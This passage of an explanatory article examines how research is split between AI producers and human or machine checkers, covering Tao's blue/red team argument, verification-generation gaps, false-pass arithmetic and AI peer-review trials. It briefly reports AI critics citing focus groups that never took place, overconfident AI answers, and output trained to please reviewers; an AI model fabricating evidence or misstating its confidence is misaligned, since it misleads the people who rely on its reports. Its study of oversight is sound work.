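# Dividing research between humans and AI: who produces and who checks

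## What it means to split research into producing and checking

Research involves producing a result, which may be a proof, a hypothesis, a program or a piece of writing, and checking whether it is right. In mathematics, the same few people traditionally did both, so they had little reason to treat them as separate jobs. That has changed because AI systems produce results quickly and cheaply, but are wrong often enough that it matters which job people give them.

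The best-known statement of the problem is a short post that Terence Tao, a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles, put on the social network Mathstodon in July 2025. Tao took his terms from computer security. In the post's opening lines, which the grugq (2025) reprinted in a security newsletter, a blue team builds a secure system and a red team looks for holes in it. Similarly, programmers write code that testers try to break, and one mathematician proposes a proof that another checks for mistakes. "Red team" here means critics of a piece of research, not the security testers whom AI companies employ under the same name.

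Tao argued that a bad member affects the two teams very differently. A digest of the post by qsort, *The Dual Roles of Blue and Red Teams in Cybersecurity*, quotes his central claim that a blue team's output is "only as strong as its weakest link". A house with a locked door and an open window is still open, and the lock may even do harm by making the owner feel safe. A red team's findings tend to add up, so a report that lists a serious vulnerability and a trivial one is more useful than a report with the serious one alone. Simple probability supports the conclusion that an unreliable contributor can ruin a blue team's work but will often improve a red team's.

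Most proposals for using AI put it on the blue team, where it produces work such as code. Tao thought it might be better to have AI tools criticise what human experts produce, given the tools' "unreliability and opacity", a phrase commenters quoted in the Hacker News thread *Tao on “blue team” vs. “red team” LLMs*.

He attached a condition to each half of the argument. Unreliable critics help only if their reports add to the work of reliable ones. A team that replaces its careful referee with an AI critic misses every error that only the referee would have found. And a blue team can still include unreliable members as long as the red team is "competent enough to catch almost all of the errors", as qsort quotes him. This second condition has turned out to matter more than his main advice.

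The programmers in the Hacker News thread found weaknesses in both halves of the argument. Some objected to the weakest-link comparison, pointing out that real defences come in layers, and a corridor with a weak door and then a strong door is as secure as the strong one. Another commenter replied that a door and a window are on the same layer, so a burglar needs to get through only one of them. How well the argument applies to research depends on which of these the work resembles. An ordinary proof is like the house with a door and a window, since every step has to hold. In a keynote at Stanford in spring 2026, *New Mathematical Workflows in the Age of AI*, Tao said that if one collaborator gets a key step wrong and nobody reviews it, the whole proof fails, whereas other sciences can usually survive a data point that is slightly off. The argument should therefore apply most strongly in mathematics,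 and less where several independent lines of evidence support the same conclusion.

The other dispute was about whether more criticism always helps. One programmer let AI add software tests almost without restriction, because a bad test is easy to delete. Another, who had spent time on old codebases, strongly disagreed. When a test fails years later, they argued, nobody can tell whether the program or the test is at fault. Bad criticism is harmless only while somebody can recognise it and discard it easily, which is a good reason to keep reliable critics, as Tao insists.

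Logicians draw a similar distinction. Baez (2025), in *Terry Tao on duality in logic*, linked the post to constructive logic, which codifies what it takes to verify a statement, and to the less familiar co-constructive logic, which codifies what it takes to refute one. He quoted the mathematician Mike Shulman, who observes that people working in constructive mathematics often need to know what counts as a refutation as well as what counts as a proof.

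### Language models, proof assistants, formalization and peer review

A language model, such as ChatGPT or Claude, is a program trained on an enormous body of text until it can continue almost any text plausibly. Tao wrote in another post that ordinary software resembles a mathematical function, because within its proper domain the same input reliably gives the same output. A language model can give different answers to the same question, and the wrong answer may look as good as the right one.

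A proof assistant, such as Lean or Rocq, is software that checks a proof step by step. Someone has to write the proof in a formal language, and a small core program, the kernel, accepts or rejects each inference. This lets people split up a large proof without trusting one another. Tao was struck that a contributor to a Lean project can prove a lemma, or intermediate result, without fully understanding the structure of the whole.

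Formalization means translating ordinary mathematics, written in prose and equations, into such a language. Doing this by hand is slow. In *Mathematical Methods and Human Thought in the Age of AI*, Klowden and Tao (2026) estimate that it takes five to ten times as much effort as writing the original proof. When AI does the translating, it is called autoformalization.

Peer review is the older method of checking. A journal sends a manuscript to a few specialists, called referees, who judge whether it is correct and important and how it relates to earlier work. Referees do not always check every line. In some fields new papers are routinely over a hundred pages long, and Klowden and Tao describe a growing reliance on whether an argument has the right "smell" to an experienced reader.

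### Generation, verification and digestion

By 2026 Tao had refined the two-way split into three stages, which he defined for proofs in the Stanford keynote. Generation means finding a complete proof. Verification means making sure that it has no errors. Digestion means understanding its main ideas: how it connects to past literature, how someone might have thought of it, and which further questions people can now use it to answer. Hypotheses and programs go through something similar, though outside mathematics verification seldom ends in a definite yes or no.

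Until roughly 2025, about a year before that talk, people did most of the work in all three stages. The stages were also about equally hard, so hardly anyone bothered to separate them. A mathematician who had spent months finding a proof had probably checked and understood most of it along the way. Tao complained that the first two stages had since become much faster while digestion "has not budged".

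Tao divided the work more finely in a conversation with Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, on 4 March 2026, which OpenAI published as *Event Replay* (2026). He listed the jobs in a mathematical project as posing the problem, thinking up strategies, choosing among them, carrying one out, verifying the result and explaining it. Mathematicians have had to be passably good at all of these, whereas laboratory sciences have technicians and project managers. Tao expects AI and formal verification to bring that sort of specialisation to mathematics, with people taking the part they are best at and software doing some of the rest.

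### How the roles have moved since the post

Researchers put AI on the blue team anyway. In Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), Tao said that 2025 was the year AI started being useful for many different tasks. By April 2026, the magazine was describing cases in which algorithms formulated a conjecture, proved it and verified the proof with minimal human intervention.

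The Erdős problems show the change. Paul Erdős left behind about a thousand open questions of very uneven difficulty, which a website now tracks. In the March conversation that OpenAI published, Tao estimated that AI tools had solved 20 or 30 of them with fairly little supervision. These were mostly neglected problems with almost no literature, and there was no progress yet on the ones that experts had worked on for decades. A few months later, *What Remains Human in Mathematics in the Age of AI* (2026) described systems that tackle difficult open problems with much less human direction.

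Formalization moved just as fast. *When Terence Tao Says AI Crossed the Critical Threshold of Math Formalization* (2026) describes Tao's 21 June 2026 report on a project to put the tedious numerical estimates of number theory into Lean. AI was completing almost every task he issued within hours. Only weeks earlier, volunteers who knew both number theory and Lean had needed weeks to claim and finish similar tasks.

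This makes the 2025 advice only partly obsolete. AI had become more capable, but it had also become usable as a producer where the red team was strict enough, which is what the proviso about blue teams had always required. Tao told Chen that the amount of automation one can usefully employ before the output turns into slop is "roughly proportionate to how stringent your verification is". The 2025 post treated the red team as either good enough or not, whereas here the share of production you can hand over grows with the strictness of the checking.

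Tao offered no measurement to support this rule of thumb, but his examples fit it. He expected quick progress in combinatorics, where people can formalize results fairly easily, and in searches for a mathematical object with certain properties, where checking the object is easy once you have it. He was much less hopeful about finding a good definition or an overarching theory. AI might propose a hundred strategies for a problem, but only a human expert could give an informed opinion on them. He had also seen this limit in First Proof, a project that tests AI on research problems it has not seen before. The proofs came in quickly, some terrible and some quite good, and the organisers had no effective way to judge how novel or interesting each one was.

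*The Generative AI Gold Rush in Theoretical and Computational Research* (2026) makes a similar distinction in theoretical work more broadly. You can run a program, pass a formal theorem to a kernel, or repeat a calculation if someone has kept the code. But it takes an expert to judge whether a result is new, whether it explains anything, and where a physical approximation stops being valid. According to The Decoder's *Terence Tao says AI drives idea generation cost to near zero*, Tao said that people can now generate thousands of theories for a single scientific problem, and that somebody then has to evaluate them.

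### Judging work one could not have produced

This makes the division of research a question of oversight, which in AI safety means people keeping competent control over what AI systems do. A traditional referee could often have written a paper like the one under review, given enough time, but a person who receives an AI-generated proof has to decide whether to rely on it even if they could not have found it themselves.

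Human authors with poor mathematical judgement tend to reveal it in how they write, and experienced readers grow suspicious before they have found the error. Klowden and Tao explain that AI text gives fewer such warnings because developers design the models to produce text that looks as much as possible like a correct human proof. The writing can look flawless even when the argument assumes, say, that all odd numbers are prime. Conversable Economist's *Overconfident AI* (2026) quotes a February 2026 interview in which Tao complained that an AI system usually either gives no good indication of how confident it is in an answer or presents every answer as completely certain.

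*What Remains Human in Mathematics in the Age of AI* keeps responsibility for a result with the researchers who present and use it. This is surely right, but it is uncomfortable for someone who cannot tell whether the result is true. The Stanford keynote includes a typical message from the Erdős website. The sender has a solution from GPT-5 and reports that the draft has passed several AI-based checks, but has no time to verify every detail and would be grateful if others did.

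According to the mathematician Ann Dooms, who invited Tao to discuss AI in education, he still recommends the blue team and red team principle and still prefers AI as the critic, now partly because people who let AI do the producing lose the skills they need to judge the results. By her account, he also holds that people who do use AI to produce work must be able to fully evaluate and refine it themselves. Taken literally, that would rule out using AI for work its user could not have done, which is much of its appeal. With a proof assistant, however, someone who could never have found a proof, and cannot follow it, may still have good grounds to accept it if the kernel accepts it and they can read the statement it proves.

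### The four ways to assign the roles

Either side of the work can go to people or to machines, which gives four arrangements, and researchers have used all of them.

In the oldest form of this split, people do both the producing and the checking. A commenter in the Hacker News thread gave the example of the RSA encryption method, for which Ron Rivest and Adi Shamir came up with schemes and Leonard Adleman's main job was to find the flaws. Tao similarly recommends in his MasterClass lessons that a collaboration have at least one optimist to come up with ideas and one pessimist to reject the crazy ones.

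A person can also produce while a machine checks, as the 2025 post advised. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) was written mainly by its human author, who used AI to polish the wording and detect imprecisions, and took full responsibility for the text's correctness.

In the reverse arrangement, AI produces and a person checks. Jacob Tsimerman, who won a Fields Medal in 2026, uses AI to speed up routine tasks and independently checks the output, according to *From Solvers to Research* (2026).

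Machines can also do both the producing and the checking. In the number theory project that Tao reported on in June 2026, AI writes the formal proofs and Lean accepts or rejects them. The *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* describe a setup in which one set of AI agents solves problems and a separate set verifies the solutions. These two kinds of checker are very different. Lean's kernel is a small program that applies fixed rules, while an AI verifier is itself a language model and can be misled by the same plausible mistake as the model that made it.

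## When checking is easier than producing, and how an imperfect checker limits the result

Handing production to AI saves work only if checking the result takes less effort than producing it. For some problems, checking takes far less. To split 8,633 into prime factors by hand, you would try dividing it by 2, 3, 5, 7 and so on until you reached 89, the 24th prime. Checking the answer, 89 × 97, takes one multiplication. Similarly, solving a sudoku can take an hour, but to check a finished grid you only look for repeats in its 27 rows, columns and boxes.

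In computer science, a yes-or-no question is in the class NP if every "yes" has a short certificate, meaning evidence that a computer can check quickly even when the problem is large. For example, 89 is a certificate that 8,633 has a factor between 2 and 90. Most computer scientists believe that some questions in NP can't be solved quickly, so finding a certificate can be vastly harder than checking one. This conjecture is written P ≠ NP, where P is the class of questions a computer can answer quickly.

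Checking is not always easier than producing. The problems in NP can't show that it is, because NP by definition contains only problems whose answers are easy to check, as the alignment researcher John Wentworth pointed out. Wentworth's *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* gives a counterexample from programming. Anyone can write a program that eventually stops, but no procedure can tell, for every possible program, whether it will stop. A commenter suggested a simpler case that reverses the factoring example. It is easy to choose two large primes and multiply them, but someone who sees only the result has to factor it to confirm that it is the product of two large primes.

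The obvious remedy is to send the factors too. Other commenters pointed out that a checker can likewise refuse any program that comes without a readable proof that it stops. A formal proof in Lean is this kind of certificate, and a checker can reasonably demand one from an AI system that can write it.

Many research claims, however, have no short certificate. "This lemma is new" and "this code has no security holes" are both claims that something does not exist anywhere in a very large space. One earlier paper containing the lemma would refute the first, and one working attack would refute the second, but nothing comparably short would establish either. This helps the red team, because a reported fault is usually much easier to confirm than the absence of faults, but it does not help anyone decide when to stop looking. As one commenter objected, you can keep finding and fixing problems without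 ever having good reason to believe that none are left.

### The dispute between Leike and Wentworth

Some researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend, plan to hand much of the field's own work to AI. Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, defended such a plan by arguing that evaluation is easier than generation, so people could spend their time judging alignment research instead of producing it.

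*Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (Leike, 2022) argues that checking is easier than producing. It starts from NP, the class of problems whose solutions can be checked quickly, but relies mostly on everyday cases. Spectators can tell who is winning a football match they could never have played in, customers can compare smartphones they could not build, and employers can judge staff in far less time than the work took. The best example from research is NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference. Writing a paper for it takes perhaps 1,000 hours or more, while reviewing one takes 12 hours, split between four reviewers. Even so, separate committees agreed on whether to accept a paper 77% of the time.

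That figure is less impressive than it looks, because if a conference accepts a quarter of its papers, two committees choosing at random would already agree on about 62% of them. Agreement is also a weak substitute for correctness, since reviewers can favor the same kind of mistake. Leike concedes that academic research is notoriously hard to evaluate and claims only that the reviews carry a meaningful signal.

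He also lists exceptions. Writing your signature is easier than judging whether a squiggle is yours. Work designed to deceive the reviewer may be much harder to evaluate than honest work. If a reviewer can only read a program because running it might be dangerous, rewriting it from scratch may be easier than finding a hidden flaw.

Wentworth objects that buyers often don't know what to look for. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, which contrasts his views with those of the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, he considers things in his house, such as his keyboard, chair and refrigerator. He expects that if he researched almost any of them in depth, he would find flaws he hadn't noticed that would have been worth paying to fix. Manufacturers have little reason to fix flaws that customers overlook. When people delegate alignment research to AI, he expects it to go wrong in the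 same way.

Several readers replied that Wentworth had attacked the wrong claim. He had shown that checking is not always *easy*, but Leike's argument only needs it to be *easier* than producing. A chair may have flaws that are hard to notice, but checking that you can sit in it comfortably is still easier than building one. Wentworth answered that being easier is not enough for AI risk, because people cannot safely outsource aligning a system if even one property necessary for survival is hard to verify.

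Leike and Wentworth are both right, but about different jobs. Leike's argument supports using AI to produce a lot of research from which people pick out the good parts. Wentworth's applies when people rely on a piece of work to be sound in every way that matters, including ways nobody has thought of, and the NeurIPS figures don't help with that. *Video and transcript of talk on automating alignment* also stresses that some alignment research is easier to evaluate than the rest, so the answer may differ across the field.

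The comparison also tends to leave out the effort of learning how to check. In the discussion of an earlier post by Leike, *A minimal viable product for alignment*, one commenter guessed that designing AES, a widely used encryption standard, took perhaps a tenth of the effort that had gone into learning to recognise a good cipher. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) makes a related point about language models. Judging an answer against a given standard is usually the easier task, but writing the standard is itself production from scratch, so an AI system that writes its own checklist can leave something off it.

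### How errors combine within a proof and among critics

Suppose a proof has 40 steps, each of which is right with probability 0.98. If the errors are independent, the whole proof is right with probability 0.98^40, or about 45%. This illustrates Tao's weakest-link argument. To be 95% sure of the whole proof, you would need to reduce the error rate from one step in 50 to about one in 780.

Critics combine much better. If each of five critics independently has a 30% chance of catching a given fault, the chance that they all miss it is 0.7^5, or about 17%, so together they catch it about 83% of the time. Ten such critics would catch it about 97% of the time.

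That calculation depends heavily on the critics being independent. Suppose that no critic can see a tenth of all faults, perhaps because they all learned from the same textbooks or, if they are AI models, from much the same text. If each critic still catches 30% of faults overall, five now catch 78% and ten catch 88%, and adding more can't raise the total above 90%. Adding a less able critic with different blind spots may then help more than adding another copy of the best one.

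*Verification Trap* (2026) shows the same kind of limit in programming tasks that rest on a false premise. An AI checker wrote tests and used them to choose among 64 candidate programs. Raising the number of tests from 5 to 30 hardly changed how often it chose a wrong program when it could have chosen a right one on one benchmark, and lowered that rate by about three points at most on another. According to the paper, the false premise had also contaminated the tests, so adding more tests only added evidence with the same flaw.

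### How many of the accepted proofs are right

A checker's error rate alone is a poor guide to how far to trust what it accepts, because that also depends on how much of the incoming work is correct. Suppose an AI system produces 1,000 candidate proofs, of which 5% are correct. If the checker passes 95% of those 50 correct proofs, it accepts 47 or 48 of them. How many wrong proofs it also accepts depends on its rate of false passes, which are wrong results that the checker accepts.

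| Wrong proofs that the checker passes | Wrong proofs accepted, of 950 | Right proofs accepted, of 50 | Share of accepted proofs that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 95 | 47.5 | 33% |
| 1% | 9.5 | 47.5 | 83% |
| 0.1% | about 1 | 47.5 | 98% |

In general, if a fraction *p* of candidates is right, and the checker passes a fraction *t* of the right ones and *f* of the wrong ones, the share of accepted work that is right is *pt* / (*pt* + (1 − *p*)*f*). The checker in this example rejects nine wrong proofs in ten, but two thirds of the proofs it accepts are wrong. Raising *t* to 100% would only increase the share that is right from 33% to about 34%. Better producers would help much more. If half the candidates were right, about 90% of the proofs accepted by the same checker would be right.

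In the *Minimal viable product* discussion, a commenter who is evidently Leike concludes that avoiding false passes matters much more than avoiding false rejections, because computing power can replace good work that the checker wrongly rejects. The commenter also doubts that unaided people could reject every bad alignment proposal, and is more hopeful about people with AI assistance.

Another commenter there imagined an extreme base rate, in which 2<sup>200</sup> possible alignment proposals would look promising to a human reviewer but only 2<sup>100</sup> of them are correct. A proposal chosen because it looks promising would then almost certainly be wrong. The numbers are invented, and a reply in the same thread pointed out that the argument would apply equally to human researchers, who do sometimes have good ideas. People do not draw their proposals at random from everything that looks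 promising. But the argument does show why the producer's aim matters, since training a system to please the reviewer can both lower *p* and raise *f*.

### Trying again until something passes

AI can make further attempts at a problem with little extra effort, so researchers can keep generating answers until the checker accepts one. With a perfect checker, this works as long as each attempt has some chance of being right. If the checker sometimes accepts wrong answers, more attempts raise the chance of getting an accepted answer but not the chance that the accepted answer is right. In the example with 10% false passes, if every attempt has the same 5% chance of success, the first accepted proof is right about a third of the time, regardless of how many attempts it took.

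*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) measured this limit on two sets of small programming tasks. Models of varying ability wrote at least 200 solutions per task for one set and 50 for the other. The researchers then ran a much larger set of hidden tests on the solutions that had passed the original tests. One task was to return only the positive numbers in a list. One solution also turned decimals into whole numbers, but it passed the original tests because they contained no decimals.

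The weaker models' passing solutions were wrong more often. As a result, some weak models could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o, a strong model at the time, even with unlimited attempts. These models are now long out of date, but false passes also limit what newer models can gain from repeated attempts.

Stroebl and colleagues also asked when to stop making attempts. They gave a correct answer a value of 1 and subtracted various penalties for a false pass. With a penalty of 4, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models in that test, even though extra attempts carried no penalty. Accepting answers then breaks even only if 80% of them are right. Results also got worse with more attempts, which the simple calculation above does not predict. The models solved the easy tasks within a few tries, so later passes came mostly from hard tasks, where a false pass was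 more likely. The likelihood of a false pass rose steeply for some models and gradually for others, and the researchers could not explain the difference.

They treated proof checkers as the exception, because a proof checker does not accept a wrong proof of the statement it is given. It may reject a good proof, or run out of time checking one, but the producer can then try again.

Later work complicates the finding about weak models. *Variation in Verification* (2025) paired a fixed AI checker with producers of different ability on mathematics problems, and found that weak producers could nearly match strong ones after checking. The checker was good at spotting the weak producers' errors, but in the 2024 experiment the weak models tended to make errors that the tests didn't cover. A false-pass rate therefore depends on both the producer and the checker, and a rate measured on one model's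 work may be badly off for another's. The 2025 paper also found that a strong checker had less of an advantage over a weak one when the producer was strong, which may mean that a strong model's remaining mistakes are hard for either checker to detect.

Researchers often call this problem a "generation-verification gap", but they use the term for two nearly opposite things. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025) defines it as the share of problems for which at least one attempt is right, minus the share for which the checker selects a right one. If a model finds a right answer to 80% of problems but the checker selects one for only 60% of all problems, the gap is 20 points, and production is ahead of checking. The paper tries to close the gap by combining several weak checkers. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) improves a single AI checker by asking it repeatedly,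 using finer scores and splitting the judgement into separate criteria. Both approaches should reduce scattered mistakes, but neither gives much reason to expect improvement on a fault that every checker overlooks.

Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, use the term for a model that can recognise a right answer better than it can produce one. They trained eight open models on invented facts, such as the cure for a nonexistent disease, and the models learned to confirm a fact before they could state it. This supports Leike's principle, at least for simple facts. But after being retrained on a changed answer, the models stated only the new answer while confirming both the new and the old. A checker like that could accept a claim that research has since overturned.

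Good checkers are also rarer than much of this research assumes. *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (2025) notes that tests miss unusual inputs, while automatic checkers for mathematics often recognise only some valid answers. *Test-Time Self-Play* (2026) therefore evaluates its method with checkers of several strengths, including artificial ones built to reject about 25%, 50% and 75% of wrong programs. In the example with 1,000 proofs, if the checker rejected 75% of the wrong ones, only 17% of the proofs it accepted would be right.

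### When layers of checking help

Checks act in series when the same error must get past all of them, and their miss rates then multiply. Two independent reviewers who each miss 20% of wrong steps will together miss only 4%, so the programmers who objected that real defences come in layers were right about layers. Tao was also right about proofs, because the steps of a proof are in parallel and a single surviving error is enough to break it.

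If both reviewers read every step of the earlier 40-step proof and the author repairs whatever they find, the chance that the whole proof is right rises from 45% to about 97%. If both skip the same five steps as routine, it rises only to 88%. Skipping an eighth of the steps nearly quadruples the risk that an error remains, and adding a third reviewer who also skips them would barely help.

A commenter in *Tao on "blue team" vs. "red team" LLMs* described a break-in that works the same way. The company had a protected network and two-factor login, but its outside help desk allegedly reset passwords for anyone who phoned. The attackers called, got into one account, and learned enough there to have the second login factor reset on another. The strong login didn't stop them because they could go around it. A deeper layer of defense did help: the company noticed the intruders and shut them out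 after about three hours.

In research, another layer of checking is therefore worth adding only if it can catch errors that the existing layers miss. *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity* (Kallel and El Louadi, 2026) describes how OpenAI supported checking by a second, independent kernel when it published ten formalized results in August 2026. This guards against a bug in the first kernel, but not against a formal statement that differs from the question mathematicians asked, because both kernels take the statement as given.

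Extra layers of checking also reject more correct proofs. If a proof must pass five independent checkers, each of which accepts 95% of correct proofs, about 23% of correct proofs will fail at least one. This loss is usually acceptable when an AI system can produce another candidate in minutes, but it is serious for a person who has spent a year on a proof.

### How fast claims arrive and how fast experts can check them

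Even a very accurate checker limits research if it is slow. Kallel and El Louadi describe this with two rates. The rate at which claims can arrive is the budget divided by the cost of generating one claim, and the rate at which experts can audit them is the available expert hours divided by the hours per audit. AI lowers the cost of generating a claim, but it does not create more specialists, and in their view it does not make the expert's part of an audit much shorter.

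They report that OpenAI gave a computing cost of under $2,000 per problem for its August results. At that price, a million dollars buys at least 500 claims. Suppose each claim takes a specialist 24 hours to audit, and the specialists in that field can spare a total of 1,200 hours a year. They can audit 50 claims, at most a tenth of the total. If the cost of generating claims halves, they can still audit only 50, at most a twentieth. The real cost per success may well be higher, because OpenAI did not say how many problems it had tried without success, but a higher cost would only delay the point at which there are more claims than specialists can audit.

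The assumption that audits stay slow is the weakest part of the argument. AI could help a specialist look up definitions or find the doubtful step, and Kallel and El Louadi expect more mathematicians to become fluent in formal languages over the coming decades. Their argument is more convincing for the next few years. When people wrote all the proofs, claims and readers came from the same group of people and increased together, but AI adds claims without adding readers.

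The number of papers is already rising quickly. *The Generative AI Gold Rush in Theoretical and Computational Research* counted 47,127 entries in the mathematics section of the preprint server arXiv between January and August 2026, up 33.5% from 35,307 in the same months of 2025. Some of these are papers from neighbouring fields also listed under mathematics, and AI may not explain the whole rise. But if mathematicians spent the same total hours checking papers as in 2025, each entry would get a quarter less of their time.

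A mediocre checker is still useful for choosing which proofs experts audit. If experts have time for 50 audits and choose at random from the 1,000 candidate proofs, they will find two or three correct ones. If they choose from those that passed the checker with 10% false passes, they will find about 17, nearly seven times as many. The checker is far too weak to certify a proof, so this benefit depends on everyone treating a pass only as a reason to audit the proof and leaving the verdict to the experts.

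## AI as the critic of human work

In 2025, Tao advised letting people do the writing and having AI look for faults. This requires relatively little trust in the AI, because people who know the work judge each objection and can ignore the bad ones. Since then, a charity evaluator, several computer science conferences and many mathematicians have tried it. AI critics find real errors that people had missed, but sorting the good objections from the bad has turned out to be much of the work.

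### One review, step by step

AAAI-26, a large AI conference, gave every paper that reached full review one AI review alongside at least two human ones. In *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale*, Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues (2026) describe a system that converted each PDF to text and gave a language model both versions. The model reviewed the paper in five stages, with separate instructions for its framing of the problem, presentation, experiments, correctness and significance. It could run Python code to test calculations and search the web for earlier work.

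The model drafted a review from these notes, checked it for claims the paper didn't support, and revised it. The final review listed strengths and weaknesses but gave no score or recommendation. Another AI check looked for problems such as a review that revealed who the authors were, and a person inspected its more serious findings. Senior committee members read the AI review with the human ones and decided which papers went forward. Authors whose papers got through the first round could reply to the AI review.

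Filtering objections can also remove good ones. Biswas and colleagues had an AI model plant 783 errors in published papers, then tested the system on them. The stage devoted to significance caught 53% of the errors about significance, but the final review mentioned only 45% of them. For the other four kinds of error, the final review did slightly better than the stage devoted to each.

Without a filter, however, the objections soon overwhelm the reader. Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues (2026) give a simple example in *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool*. Suppose a model returns ten objections each time it reads a paper, with a 10% chance that one of them identifies a serious error. You would have to run it ten times and read about 100 objections to find one serious error. Their tool, PAT, instead divides the paper into parts, spends more computing power on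 the difficult ones, and merges the reports at the end, using a web search to catch references to papers or theorems that don't exist.

A stricter design gives the filtering to a separate agent. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* describes OSVerify, in which one agent proposes errors and another tries to validate them. Using an older model, OSVerify found an error in a number theory paper after twelve rounds of checking with three leading systems had found nothing wrong. This is one case, chosen by someone who works on these systems, but it suggests that how you organise the checking can matter as much as which model you use.

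### GiveWell's test on its own research

GiveWell researches which charities do the most good per dollar and directs hundreds of millions of dollars a year based on its conclusions. GiveWell's *What We Learned from Using AI to Red Team Our Research* (2025) is an unusually frank account of how AI critics performed on that research between May and September 2025.

Staff first had ChatGPT write a 15–20 page summary of the academic literature on a programme. They gave this summary to a model along with GiveWell's report and internal documents. They asked the model to generate 20–30 possible criticisms, check whether the report already dealt with each one, estimate how much each would affect cost-effectiveness, and return the best 15. Researchers who worked on the programme then read the list and picked out the criticisms that deserved a closer look.

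| Programme | Criticisms returned | Worth pursuing, new to GiveWell | Worth pursuing, already known to GiveWell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water chlorination | about 15 | 1 | 3 |
| Treating acute malnutrition | about 25 | 1 | 1 |
| Syphilis screening in pregnancy | about 15 | 2 | 1 |
| Malaria vaccines | about 15 | 1 | 1 |
| Seasonal malaria drugs | three separate versions | 0 | 3 |
| Bed nets | about 15 | 1 | 2 |

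The known problems in the last column are a useful test because they were missing from the documents the model received. For the seasonal malaria drugs, they included monitoring problems that a human team had taken several weeks to find.

One of the new criticisms concerned the treatment of malnourished children. Programmes weigh children on admission, when they are at their worst, and again at discharge. A child's weight fluctuates, so some of the apparent recovery would have happened without treatment. GiveWell agreed that this probably inflated its estimates.

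About 85% of the criticisms were not useful, either because they were unlikely to affect the conclusions or because they were based on a misunderstanding of the research. Some were about data that GiveWell doesn't use. Others included estimates of the harm, such as a 15–25% loss of cost-effectiveness, with no real basis. One criticism, that free chlorine dispensers discourage investment in piped water, was reasonable, but the evidence given for it came from focus groups in Kenya and Malawi that never took place.

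The AI critics rarely found anything new about bed nets, which GiveWell had already studied thoroughly. They also struggled with the cost-effectiveness spreadsheets, which often have over 1,500 lines and ten or more tabs. Brendan Phillips of GiveWell wrote that criticism of these spreadsheets would be the most valuable.

Staff spent about 75 minutes on each programme, including an hour reading the output. Excluding the malaria drugs, which had several versions, that is about an hour for each new issue worth pursuing, not counting the time needed to investigate it. That is little time if the issue matters, but GiveWell didn't expect any of the output to change its grants much. By contrast, its *Progress on Issues We Identified During Top Charities Red Teaming* estimates that a human exercise in 2023 led to about $37 million in grants GiveWell wouldn't otherwise have made and prevented about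 $20 million in others, out of roughly $340 million.

When GiveWell presented the experiment on the Effective Altruism Forum, a reader complained that the AI's objections came without sources. GiveWell had singled out one objection as a real contribution, that muddy floodwater makes chlorine less effective, but the AI cited nothing to support it. The reader argued that a human critic would have made the point much easier to check, and asked whether researchers might have learned more by spending the same time on the literature.

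GiveWell replied that its researchers asked for sources after seeing the objections, and only for those that looked credible, because demanding many citations at the start had produced worse criticisms. This saves time, but the first selection then depends on how plausible an objection sounds. GiveWell had not rigorously compared AI criticism with ordinary reading, but it had the impression that AI criticism was worth the time for syphilis and not for bed nets.

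These results are already somewhat dated. By December 2025, GiveWell's informal estimate of the useful share had risen from 15% to about 30%. An outside critic argued in *GiveWell’s AI red-teaming limitations aren’t a model problem* that the problem was asking one model to do everything in a single pass, and built a six-stage system instead. GiveWell replied in the comments on that post that it had since built its own multi-agent system, which performed better.

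### Trials at four conferences

*Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025) describes the most rigorous trial, which used AI to criticise reviewers' work at ICLR, another large AI conference. The researchers selected about half of the conference's 44,831 reviews at random for AI feedback. An hour after a reviewer submitted a selected review, the system could send private suggestions about vague comments, questions that the paper already answered, and rude remarks. Two copies of a model wrote suggestions, and further steps merged them and removed inaccurate or petty ones. One reviewer had asked how a method performed on the language model Llama. The system pointed to a table with results for Llama 2, and the reviewer changed the question to ask about Llama 3.

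Thakkar and colleagues found that 26.6% of reviewers who received AI suggestions revised their reviews, compared with 9.4% of the control group. This comparison slightly overstates the effect because it leaves out reviews that were selected for suggestions but got none, mostly because they were already good. With those included, the revised share could be as low as 22%, which is still a large effect. Reviewers adopted only about 18% of the individual suggestions. Two researchers who didn't know which version was which preferred the revised one in 89% of 100 cases, but these cases were drawn from reviews that had adopted most of their suggestions.

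Papers whose reviews were eligible for feedback had an acceptance rate of 32.3%, compared with 30.8% for the others, but the difference was not statistically significant. The trial is good evidence that AI can get people to write more specific reviews, but it didn't measure whether the reviews became more accurate. The system seldom pointed out reviewers' misunderstandings because its designers required it to quote the passage that proved the reviewer wrong.

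At AAAI-26, an AI system reviewed all 22,977 papers in less than a day, for under a dollar each. Biswas and colleagues then collected 5,834 survey responses about the AI and human reviews. Respondents rated the AI reviews higher than the human ones on six of nine criteria. The largest advantage was in identifying technical errors, at 0.67 points on a scale from −2 to 2. They also thought the AI reviews focused more on minor issues and made more technical errors of their own.

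Among reviewers and committee members, 47% agreed that the AI review raised concerns a person would have had difficulty catching, and 49% agreed that it missed points a person would probably have caught. Only 14% said it had changed their view of the paper. Most of the extra concerns may have been minor, or reviewers may have already made up their minds. Participation was voluntary, so the survey can't establish the reason or whether the conference made better decisions.

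STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, let authors get comments on their manuscript once from PAT, the AI, before they submitted. STOC is a good place to look for errors because its reviewers rarely check proofs in full, according to Jayaram and colleagues. Of the 124 authors who answered a survey, about 12% said PAT had found a substantial problem in their theory that took more than an hour to fix. At ICML, a machine learning conference that ran the same kind of trial, 35% of 733 respondents said the same. One author described "an embarrassingly simple bug that evaded us for months", and fixing it meant changing or adding seven or eight pages.

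Only 56% of the STOC respondents said the comments were mostly or entirely factual, but 97% said they would use the tool again. The wrong comments evidently didn't bother them much, presumably because authors know their own paper well enough to dismiss a bad objection quickly. The survey had no comparison group and included only authors who chose to respond. Most of the people who reported the results work for Google, which built the tool.

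### How many errors AI critics find, and how many they invent

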